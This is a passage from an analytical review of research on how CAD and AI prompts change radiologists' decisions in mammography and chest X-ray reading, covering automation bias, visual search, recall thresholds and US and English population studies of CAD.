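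Specificity on the 14 falsely flagged healthy women rose from 21% to 39%. Automation bias would have lowered it, because readers who follow false flags should recall more healthy women. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser said that the readers judged false prompts well but were susceptible to being misled when a prompt was missing.

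Another plausible explanation is that the AI's low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried three prompts, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company and counted an examination as positive only if its score reached 40, so by that standard this "false flag" was a correct negative result.

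Readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Going by the medians, the odds of recall fell by a factor of about 2.4 for the falsely flagged women and 3.8 for the women whose cancers the AI missed. As in the CAD studies, recalls fell most where the aid had missed a cancer, but they fell elsewhere too.

It is hard to attribute all of this to the AI because every reader worked without it first. Anything else that changed over the six weeks could also have contributed, such as familiarity with the test or a growing sense of having recalled too many women. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving half of the readers the AI first. The test set was also far from normal practice, since two-thirds of the women had cancer and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

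### Shorter searches

A reader might miss an unprompted cancer because they stop searching too soon, or because they notice it but take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. Eye-tracking can help distinguish these explanations because it shows whether the reader looked at the cancer.

There is good evidence that AI narrows radiologists' visual search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without the Transpara AI software. With the AI, the radiologists looked directly or almost directly at 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers, up from 4.4.

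The narrower search did no visible harm on average. Sensitivity was 81.7% without the AI and 87.2% with it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the radiologists became better at ranking cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases. When the AI marks the right place, spending less time on the rest of the breast does little harm. The danger is that radiologists will miss cancers outside the marked regions, and an average over all 75 cancers is a poor measure of that risk.

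The study's design may have partly protected the radiologists. According to Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, they saw the AI's overall risk category from the start but had to click a button to see its marks. They seem to have searched as usual until they clicked, then concentrated on the marked regions. But *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, reports that they spent less time on examinations the AI rated as low risk. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score "likely reassured radiologists".

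Taib and colleagues found smaller changes in gaze. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On cases the AI falsely flagged, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie reports this result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false flags.) Gaze did not change when the AI was right.

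The researchers interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less and so missed cancers. The rate is weak evidence for this, because such a small drop could hardly explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity unless the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer. A rate for the whole image cannot show where they would have landed.

An older experiment gives better evidence that missing prompts cause readers to miss cancers, because the researchers controlled the aid's accuracy. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases once without prompts and once with each combination of two detection rates (90% or 50% of the lesions prompted) and two false-prompt rates (0.5 or 2 per image). The most accurate prompts improved their performance. When the prompts were less accurate,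 the radiologists missed more lesions in areas without prompts.

Lesion difficulty is unlikely to explain this result. Lowering the detection rate from 90% to 50% removes prompts from lesions that the program had found, and these are probably easier on average than the 10% it already missed. If the prompts had no influence, the radiologists should therefore have missed unprompted lesions less often. But the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to look at the lesions they missed or looked and dismissed them.

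### Cancers noticed and dismissed

Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some of their readers found an abnormality, were unsure about it, and decided against recall because CAD had not marked it. These readers would have been using CAD to judge suspicious areas as well as to find them. The researchers also cite observations of readers using similar tools this way.

Researchers who study gaze divide missed cancers into search errors, where the eyes never reach the cancer, recognition errors, where they rest on it only briefly, and decision errors, where the reader looks for some time and still does not recall the woman. If the absence of a prompt mainly made readers dismiss what they had seen, decision errors should become more common. Gommers and colleagues found no significant change in any of the three with the AI. But their radiologists missed cancers only 165 times without the AI and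 115 times with it, so there were few errors of each type. A test restricted to the cancers the AI missed would have even fewer.

Alberdi and colleagues analysed the British CAD trial lesion by lesion and found that readers with CAD marked unprompted signs of cancer less often, and also rated them as suspicious less often. If readers had merely become less worried about these signs, they should have kept marking them but given them lower ratings. They had therefore either not seen the unmarked signs or dismissed them completely.

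Al-Bazzaz and colleagues collected more direct evidence that readers give up on findings. Three Swedish radiologists shared the double reading of mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Across both readings of each examination, the radiologists' assessments changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. Random inconsistency would have produced a more even split. Nearly all the abandoned findings were ones the radiologist had originally placed in the lowest positive category, BI-RADS 3. The radiologists almost never gave up findings they had rated as clearly suspicious.

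Of the 168 positive readings that the radiologists abandoned, 111 were of healthy women and 57 were of women with cancer, so the change was usually correct. The counts reported by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues do not support their conclusion that wrong AI results led radiologists to drop subtle signs, such as tissue distortion, more often than conspicuous ones, such as calcifications. The first reader dropped 29 of 100 examinations with a distortion and eight of 100 with calcifications, but most of the women with distortions were healthy. The reader wrongly dropped six examinations with a distortion and five with calcifications.

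The radiologists did not see their earlier decisions during the second session, so in some cases they may have missed a sign they had noticed six weeks before. The changes were concentrated in doubtful findings. This pattern fits radiologists dismissing signs they saw better than it fits a shortened search, but it would also fit a general reluctance to recall patients.

### A higher threshold for recall

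The same Swedish study provides the clearest evidence of such a reluctance. When the radiologists used AI, their sensitivity after the final consensus discussion fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists had moved towards its pattern of more missed cancers and fewer false positives. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it.

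This may be a reasonable trade-off. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers, but in a set with as many cancers as healthy women. Screening involves about 80 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so even a much smaller rise in specificity would spare many healthy women a recall for each additional missed cancer.

The experiment itself may also have caused part of the shift. When other radiologists originally read these mammograms in routine screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. The study radiologists recalled far more women, probably because they realised that cancer was common in the set. The AI, whose threshold suited ordinary screening, then brought their recall rate part of the way back down. Readers in a screening programme already recall few women, so an aid has less room to lower their recall rate.

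Hall quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who notes that false negatives become more common as disease becomes rarer. Cancer is even rarer among women with low AI scores than in screening as a whole. Readers who know this could both search less and demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman.

### When a missing prompt is good evidence

Alberdi and colleagues point out that it may be rational for readers to rely on the absence of a prompt. Research on warning systems supports this, because not responding when no alarm sounds can be sensible if the alarm usually works and checking everything takes a lot of effort.

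In the British trial, a film without prompts was less likely to show cancer than a film with them. Each of the trial's three sets contained about 20 cancers, and only one or two of them had no prompts. The paper's text gives CAD's specificity in these sets as 23% to 41%, but its table lists six to 11 healthy cases without prompts out of about 40 in each set, or roughly 15% to 28%. With either range, films from healthy women lacked prompts more often than films from women with cancer.

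The table's ranges imply that, over the whole trial, four or five of the 60 women with cancer and between 23 and 28 of the 120 healthy women had no prompts. A third of all the women had cancer, but only about 15% of those without prompts did. The odds of cancer for women without prompts were a little over a third of the odds for all the women. If the same ratio held in English screening, where about 12 in 1,000 women have cancer, about four in 1,000 women without prompts would have it.

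Suppose that readers in that programme reacted to unmarked films as strongly as those in Study 1 seemed to. Among 1,000 women, CAD would leave about 200 healthy women and one woman with cancer unmarked. Readers now recall about 3% of healthy women, or six of those 200. Halving that rate would spare three women a needless recall. A 25-percentage-point drop in sensitivity for the one unmarked cancer would add about 0.25 missed cancers on average. Roughly 12 healthy women would therefore be spared recall for each additional cancer missed, which may be reasonable depending on the harm of each error.

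Readers can learn such a habit only from experience with the aid, and the habit becomes dangerous if the aid's errors become more common. In the set for Studies 1 and 2, one in three unmarked cases was a cancer (nine of 27), compared with about one in seven in the trial that the Study 1 readers had learned from. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

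Trust may also form quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggested BI-RADS categories were all correct, to make the supposed AI credible. Inexperienced readers then rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more often, but still rated most of those cases incorrectly. These readers were shown an explicit wrong answer, which may well be harder to resist than a missing prompt.

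Cases without prompts are common in practice, so readers have many chances to form such habits. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* covers 315 cancers and 861 randomly chosen healthy women from two screening centres. CAD placed no prompts on 36% of all cases.

Even when the aid's overall accuracy stays the same, the average value of a missing prompt misleads readers about hard cancers. Suppose a reader has noticed a doubtful spot and CAD has not marked it. By Bayes' rule,

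odds of cancer after seeing no prompt = odds before × P(no prompt if cancer) / P(no prompt if harmless).

Suppose CAD misses each kind of cancer as often as it did in the British trial and leaves 80% of harmless but doubtful spots unmarked. Suppose also that the reader initially puts the chance of cancer at 10%. The table shows how far a missing prompt should lower that chance, depending on which kind of cancer the spot might be.

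| If the spot were a cancer, it would be | Chance that CAD leaves it unmarked | Chance of cancer after seeing no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17.8% | 2.4% |
| Of average difficulty | 31.7% | 4.2% |
| Difficult | 73.3% | 9.2% |

A missing prompt is almost no evidence against a difficult cancer, because CAD would probably miss it. But readers are most likely to be unsure about these cases and to rely on the aid. A reader who recalls women above a 5% risk and relies on the average value of a missing prompt would estimate this woman's risk at 4.2% and not recall her, although her chance of having cancer is still 9.2%.

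## Why did population studies of CAD in mammography find no net benefit?

Most of the evidence on how prompts change readers' decisions comes from test sets with many cancers. But American clinics used CAD on millions of women, nearly all of them healthy, and several research teams compared screening results with and without it.

### How CAD spread in the United States

The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Use then rose because of changes in payment. In 2001 Congress required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised its fee. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*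 (2012), a study of Medicare records, found that CAD was used for 3.6% of screening mammograms among women aged 67 to 89 in 2001 and 60.5% in 2006. By 2008 the figure was 74% across Medicare.

Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Masud and colleagues point out that clinics received no extra payment for having a second radiologist read the mammogram.

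Lehman and colleagues estimate that CAD cost the United States over $400 million a year. This estimate must already include private fees, which are higher than Medicare's $7 fee. By the paper's figures, radiologists used CAD on about 26 million screening mammograms a year, which would cost only $180 million at $7 each. Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), a press release about the study, therefore cannot be right that the estimate is likely too low because it assumes Medicare's fee.

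### Screening with and without CAD

David Gur and colleagues published an early large comparison of mammography with and without CAD in 2004. At one centre in Pittsburgh, 24 radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 women without CAD and 3.55 with it, and recalled 11.4% of women either way. The 95% confidence interval for the change in cancers found ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise, so a substantial benefit remained possible. HealthDay notes that the radiologists were highly trained and worked at a high-volume academic centre, and Gur limited his conclusion to "our environment".

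Three years later, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 facilities in three states, seven of which had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies became 20% more common. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study questions accuracy of breast CAD* (2007) reports the team's estimate that 156 women were falsely recalled and 14 unnecessary biopsies were performed for each additional cancer found.

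Defenders of CAD objected that radiologists had used it for only 7% of the study's mammograms and that different radiologists had read the rest. Yee (2008) adds in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that the CAD users were fairly new to the software, having read an average of 821 mammograms with it.

Fenton's team repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), using more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. Specificity was lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.85 to 0.89). If specificity were 90% without CAD, it would be 88.7% with it, or 13 more false recalls per 1,000 women without cancer. Sensitivity hardly differed (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.33).

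MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that the researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in their study. Film has to be scanned before the software can analyse it, which may make CAD perform worse. The team also assumed that radiologists used CAD for every mammogram once their facility had it.

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it, and cancer registries recorded 3,159 cancers within a year of screening. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and the radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with CAD does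 not explain them.

Most worryingly, the 107 radiologists in the study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had lower sensitivity with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). In a comparison of each radiologist's own results, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97).

Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup analysis. It also depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the study's mammograms read without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, or two per radiologist. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of these, compared with 38 at their miss rate with CAD, a difference of about 14 cancers.

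Fenton responded with an editorial arguing that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to Imaging Technology News' *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve* (2015).

### One reader with CAD against two readers

British researchers instead tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both. According to AuntMinnie (2008), 28,723 of the women had both. Of the 227 cancers that screening found in this group, double reading found 199 and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with one reader and CAD.

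This trial had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it did not measure what CAD adds to one reader. AuntMinnie cites evidence that a second reader raises cancer detection by 4% to 14%. If one reader with CAD matched two readers, CAD must have raised detection by a similar amount, and this trial is evidence for a benefit.

The two methods found partly different cancers. At least one method found each of the 227 cancers, so the totals imply that both methods found 170, only the two readers found 29, and only the single reader with CAD found 28. Readers also disagree with each other without CAD, so the trial does not show how many of these 57 differences CAD caused.

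Although CAD matched the second reader, it did not save money. Masud and colleagues cite a cost analysis covering the same number of women, in which replacing the second reader with CAD cost an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit. The equipment, training and additional follow-up tests cost more than was saved on readers' time.

### Studies that found a gain

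The most favourable results came from sequential studies, in which a radiologist records a decision, looks at the prompts and then records a second decision. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey found almost 20% more cancers this way among 12,860 women.

Matthew Gromet's study of 231,221 mammograms, which Yee presents as a rebuttal to Fenton, compared two periods at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina. The practice used double reading until 2003 and then single reading with CAD. Nine radiologists did the first readings in the earlier period and all the CAD readings in the later one. Sensitivity was 81.4% for the first reader alone, 88.0% for double reading and 90.4% for one reader with CAD.

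However, a single reader with CAD found only 4.20 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.12 for the first reader alone and 4.46 for double reading. Sensitivity rose much more than the detection rate because its denominator, the number of known cancers, differed between the two periods. Dividing each detection rate by its sensitivity gives 5.1 known cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading period and 4.6 in the CAD period. In the double-reading period, a cancer that only the second reader found counted as a miss by the first. The CAD period had no second reader to find such cancers. If there were really 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, sensitivity with CAD was about 83%, and the gain over a single reader without CAD was less than 2 percentage points instead of 9.

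The table compares single reading with and without CAD in four of the American studies.

| Study | Recall rate without CAD | Recall rate with CAD | Cancers found per 1,000 without CAD | Cancers found per 1,000 with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.49 | 3.55 |
| Fenton, 2007 (seven facilities) | 10.1% | 13.2% | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Gromet, 2008 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 4.12 | 4.20 |
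| Lehman and colleagues | 9.1% | 8.7% | 4.10 | 4.06 |

The number of cancers found barely changed in any of them, including the one that defenders of CAD cite.

Reviews that pooled the research disagree less than they seem to, because sensitivity can rise while the number of cancers found hardly changes, as Gromet's results show. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of ten studies, in which CAD significantly increased recalls but not cancer detection. Masud and colleagues cite a later review in which most studies that added CAD to a single reader reported higher sensitivity, again with more recalls.

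### Finding cancers earlier without finding more

Robert Nishikawa, the Chicago researcher who tested CAD on missed cancers, argued at a 2011 conference that comparing detection rates before and after CAD is the wrong way to measure its benefit. In his hypothetical example, 100 new cancers become detectable each year, radiologists miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, and they find every missed cancer at the next annual screen (AuntMinnie, 2011).

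| | New cancers found | Last year's misses found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| First year with CAD | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Each later year with CAD | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The number of cancers detected rises for one year and then returns to 100. CAD has halved the number of misses, and ten women a year have their cancer found a year earlier, but the detection rate is the same as before. In general, if radiologists eventually find every cancer through screening, the number they find each year settles at the number of new cancers per year, whatever their miss rate.

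Measured sensitivity can understate the benefit in the same way. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year while another 200 appear after a negative screen, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have been missed until the next screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%, because the earlier figure did not count those 100 cancers as misses. Counting them would have put the earlier sensitivity at 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, so the real gain is about 9 points, although the measured gain is about 2.

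Hidden misses can make a gain look small, or make it disappear once the first year's surplus is over, but they cannot turn it into a loss. So they cannot explain why Fenton's 2011 study reported lower sensitivity in facilities with CAD than in those without it, although Levman suggests they could. They also do not explain the lower sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists.

Nishikawa's argument is strongest for cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. If CAD also helped readers find cancers that would have caused symptoms before then, interval cancers should become less common. Lehman and colleagues found no sign of this, with 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.62 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

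Nishikawa proposed judging CAD by whether cancers are smaller and at an earlier stage when found, and the results on these measures are mixed. In Fenton's 2011 study, invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller and at no earlier a stage. In the Medicare study, the number of invasive cancers was the same, but those found with CAD were more likely to be at stage I or II than at stage III or IV (odds ratio 1.27, interval 1.14 to 1.41). Nishikawa predicted this pattern, although unmeasured differences between the women could also have produced it. Masud and colleagues cite another Medicare analysis that found no clinically significant change in stage as CAD spread.

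Nishikawa preferred sequential studies because they show directly which cancers a radiologist finds only after seeing the CAD prompts. In seven large sequential studies, CAD increased detection by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, while the share of recalled women who had cancer fell only from 5.0% to 4.9%. These figures imply about 27 extra recalls per additional cancer, far fewer than Fenton's estimate of 156 false recalls. One passage in AuntMinnie's article gives the increase in detection as 5.3% instead of 9.3%.

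But sequential studies have their own biases. Radiologists who know that prompts are coming may give the mammogram only a quick first look, as Nishikawa acknowledged, and cancers they would have found with a proper reading are then counted as gains from CAD. They may also read more carefully than usual because researchers are recording their misses, which would make CAD look less useful. If radiologists follow the labelling and never dismiss a finding for lacking a prompt, a sequential study can record cancers gained but not cancers lost. The size of these biases is unknown, so the gain in ordinary practice could be well below 9.3%.

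### Few missed cancers and thousands of false prompts

CAD can help find an additional cancer only when the radiologist would have missed it, which Nishikawa estimated happens in probably fewer than one woman in 1,000. CAD also produces about three false prompts per examination, according to Group Health Research Institute. The table shows how many false prompts a radiologist would see for each additional cancer found, assuming that radiologists find 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women without CAD.

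| Increase in cancers found | Extra cancers per 1,000 women | False prompts per extra cancer | Extra cancers a year for a radiologist reading 2,000 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Freer and Ulissey) | 0.8 | 3,700 | 1.6 |
| 9.3% (Nishikawa's seven studies) | 0.4 | 7,900 | 0.8 |
| 1.7% (Gur) | 0.07 | 43,000 | 0.1 |

Even with the 20% gain, this radiologist would dismiss about 6,000 false prompts a year to find one or two extra cancers.

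A benefit from CAD is hard to detect partly because it takes a very large study. Fenton and colleagues estimated in 2007 that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms, half with CAD and half without. Lehman and colleagues had more than enough with CAD but only about a third of the required number without it. Small samples cannot explain the extra recalls in Fenton's studies, because those studies included many healthy women and the increases were clear. Lehman and colleagues found no such increase with digital mammograms, so CAD did not inevitably raise recall rates.

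### More ductal carcinoma in situ

Population studies record what kind of cancer each woman had, so they can test whether CAD mainly finds ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. DCIS often shows up as calcifications, which CAD marks better than masses.

Radiologists in Lehman's study found more DCIS with CAD than without it (1.2 versus 0.9 cases per 1,000 women; odds ratio 1.39, interval 1.03 to 1.87), but about the same number of invasive cancers (2.9 versus 3.0 per 1,000). In the Medicare study, the odds of DCIS were 17% higher with CAD, and invasive cancer was equally common. Fenton's 2007 study had the same pattern, with 34% more DCIS and 12% fewer invasive cancers after the seven facilities introduced CAD, though neither change was statistically significant by itself.

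Levman considers this shift a benefit because DCIS has a better prognosis than invasive cancer. It is a benefit if the extra cases would otherwise have become invasive. But many cases of DCIS grow slowly or never become dangerous, and finding those exposes women to treatment without preventing anything. Testing whether the extra detections prevent invasive cancer would require counting invasive cancers for years, but these studies followed women for only about a year after each screen.

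CAD may have changed which cancers radiologists found without changing the total. With CAD, they may have found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) but missed a few more invasive cancers. The evidence for the increase in DCIS is good, but the evidence for the missed invasive cancers is weak.

### Differences between clinics

Clinics with CAD may have differed from the others in their patients, staff or equipment. Lehman and colleagues write that women in the two groups were similar in the time since their last mammogram, but in their table 73% of women screened with CAD had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. This could make CAD look worse, because a recent screen has already caught many of the conspicuous cancers and left the harder ones. The groups also differed in race and ethnicity, as 83% of women screened with CAD were white and non-Hispanic, compared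 with 49% of those screened without it.

Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. The odds ratio for sensitivity is 0.83 when calculated directly from the published counts and 0.81 after adjustment. So measured differences between the women do not seem to be hiding a benefit, though unmeasured ones still could, for example if clinics used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

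Comparing the same radiologists at sites with and without CAD removes differences in skill but not differences between the sites. Ridley's *How will AI impact image interpretation process?* describes a study of four radiologists who worked both at a practice with CAD and at a hospital without it. Their recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, but not significantly. Other differences between the sites could have caused or concealed an effect.

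The English trial avoids this problem because most of its mammograms were read both ways. Its encouraging result makes it harder to conclude from the American data that CAD cannot help. But the trial took place in a programme with much lower recall rates, and readers in a trial may use the software more carefully than radiologists do in everyday practice.

### Dismissed prompts, shared misses and reliance on CAD

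Several other explanations depend on how the radiologist responded to each prompt. Population databases record the final assessment and whether the woman had cancer, but not where the prompts were or what the radiologist thought before seeing them. Researchers can use these databases to check whether an explanation is compatible with the totals, but they need other data to support it.

Readers dismissed many correct prompts in the British reader trial, and they would have even more reason to do so in a clinic, where nearly every prompt is false. A reader who ignores almost every prompt will gain little from the correct ones. Masud and colleagues cite a study in which five radiologists read 267 cases with CAD. The radiologists spent 19% longer on each case, and their confidence changed in 22% of cases, but they changed their conclusion in only five cases.

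CAD also often misses the same cancers as readers. In the Florence study by Ciatto and colleagues, CAD marked 10 of the 11 missed cancers that had shown a clear abnormality, but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs.

A rough calculation suggests that CAD could have raised sensitivity in Lehman's study by only about 1.3 percentage points. Among women screened without CAD, 0.62 of the 4.9 known cancers per 1,000 were interval cancers. The estimate assumes that a fifth of these were visible at the screen, as in England, that CAD would correctly mark half of the visible ones, and that radiologists would act on every correct prompt. The true limit may be higher, because cancers that appear within a year of a screen are more likely to have been visible than those that appear within three years. But a gain of one or two points is too small for these studies to detect.

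Radiologists may also have relied on CAD instead of making a full first reading. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the consultant Bonnie Rush criticises radiologists who look at the prompts before the images. The radiologist Wendie Berg suggests that her colleagues may have become complacent about subtle masses and asymmetries, which CAD marks less well than calcifications. According to *Diagnostic Imaging*, Fenton and his co-authors suggested that radiologists follow the rules for using CAD less strictly in practice than in trials.

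Radiologists' reliance on CAD could explain both the good results of sequential studies and the poor results in practice. It also fits the lower sensitivity of Lehman's 107 radiologists, who Lehman suggested may have ignored suspicious areas that CAD had not marked. However, her paper cites a large reader study of digital mammograms whose researchers concluded that CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. Reliance on CAD remains a plausible guess because nobody in the population studies recorded how long radiologists looked at the images before turning on the prompts.

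### Did gains and losses cancel out?

The British reader trial suggests that CAD can help or harm, depending on the reader and the cancer. The population studies do not show whether this happened in clinics, because researchers did not measure the difficulty of each cancer or each radiologist's unaided ability. William Poller, a breast imaging specialist quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, objected to Fenton's first study for this reason, saying that the key was to break down the results by experience.

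Gur's team reported separate results for seven radiologists who had each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms in three years. These seven found 3.61 cancers per 1,000 women without CAD and 3.49 with it. The rate for all 24 radiologists rose slightly, so the other 17 must have found more cancers per 1,000 women with CAD than without it. These results are consistent with CAD helping less practised readers and slightly hurting the most practised. But the fall among the seven could easily have been due to chance, and the number of mammograms someone reads is a poor measure of ability.

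Breast density is the closest these studies come to a measure of case difficulty, because cancers are generally harder to see in dense tissue. Lehman and colleagues report how many cancers radiologists found at each density level.

| Breast density | Found with CAD | Found without CAD | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fatty | 147 of 163 (90%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −4 points |
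| Scattered dense tissue | 717 of 810 (89%) | 135 of 151 (89%) | −1 point |
| Mostly dense | 783 of 949 (83%) | 123 of 143 (86%) | −4 points |
| Extremely dense | 102 of 144 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | −6 points |

Sensitivity was no higher with CAD at any level of breast density. If CAD had helped on easy cancers and harmed on hard ones, sensitivity should have risen in fatty breasts and fallen in dense ones. The numbers are too small to rule out that pattern, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in extremely dense breasts runs from about −24 to +12 points. Density was also missing for 40% of examinations without CAD and 14% of those with it. Because density is only a rough guide to how hard a cancer is, opposite effects on easy and hard cancers could still cancel out within each density level.

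## Does modern AI help more on hard cases or on easy ones?

Collab-CXR, a public dataset from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, records how well each radiologist read without the aid, which the population studies of CAD did not. In the experiment, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without modern AI. They estimated the probability of findings such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. With AI, they also saw the software's probabilities for 15 findings. The reference standard is the average probability given by five expert radiologists.

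The experiment had three designs, as Martin explains.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 30 patients without AI, a different 30 with it |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | The same patients both ways, in separate sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | The same patients, first without AI, then again with it |

Design 2 gives the cleanest comparison. In Design 3, radiologists may have improved partly because they looked at each X-ray twice.

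### Do weaker readers gain more?

In 2024 Feiyang Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists, all from Designs 1 and 2. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst. AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Some of this spread is chance. After Yu's team corrected for it, the half who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points, and the other half got worse by about 0.4.

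Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would be in which half. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools made no significant difference. When the team measured skill and benefit on separate patients, radiologists with larger unaided errors gained slightly more, but not significantly. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit (*p* < 0.001) if both were measured on the same patients, but this was because of regression to the mean.

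The AI's error mattered far more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Mistakes that large were rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the first group.

Martin's November 2026 analysis includes all 227 radiologists and counts an answer as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, so AI removed about one error in 20. Martin then related each radiologist's improvement to their accuracy without AI and their calibration, both measured on other patients. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy without AI.

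Accuracy alone was weakly associated with improvement. A radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average improved by 0.34 points less (*p* = 0.052), but among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the difference was 0.69 points (*p* = 0.005). Better-calibrated radiologists improved more, by 0.49 points per standard deviation (*p* = 0.026).

The first coefficient should equal the second plus 0.49 times the slope of calibration on accuracy. This holds if the slope is about 0.7, so the less accurate radiologists were usually also worse calibrated. They had more errors to correct but were probably worse at judging when to accept a correction, and the two effects partly cancelled.

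So Yu and Martin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Before any adjustment for calibration, both found that weaker readers gained slightly more, and neither result was statistically significant. Martin's clearer result applies only to weak readers who know how weak they are. A hospital deciding whether to give AI to its less accurate radiologists would have to accept their existing calibration, so the smaller figure of 0.34 points is the relevant one.

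Martin's result is also somewhat fragile. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's, neither trait was significantly associated with improvement. The calibration result was also not significant in Design 1 alone, in Design 2 alone, or with two other measures of calibration.

### A trial in which the AI was far ahead

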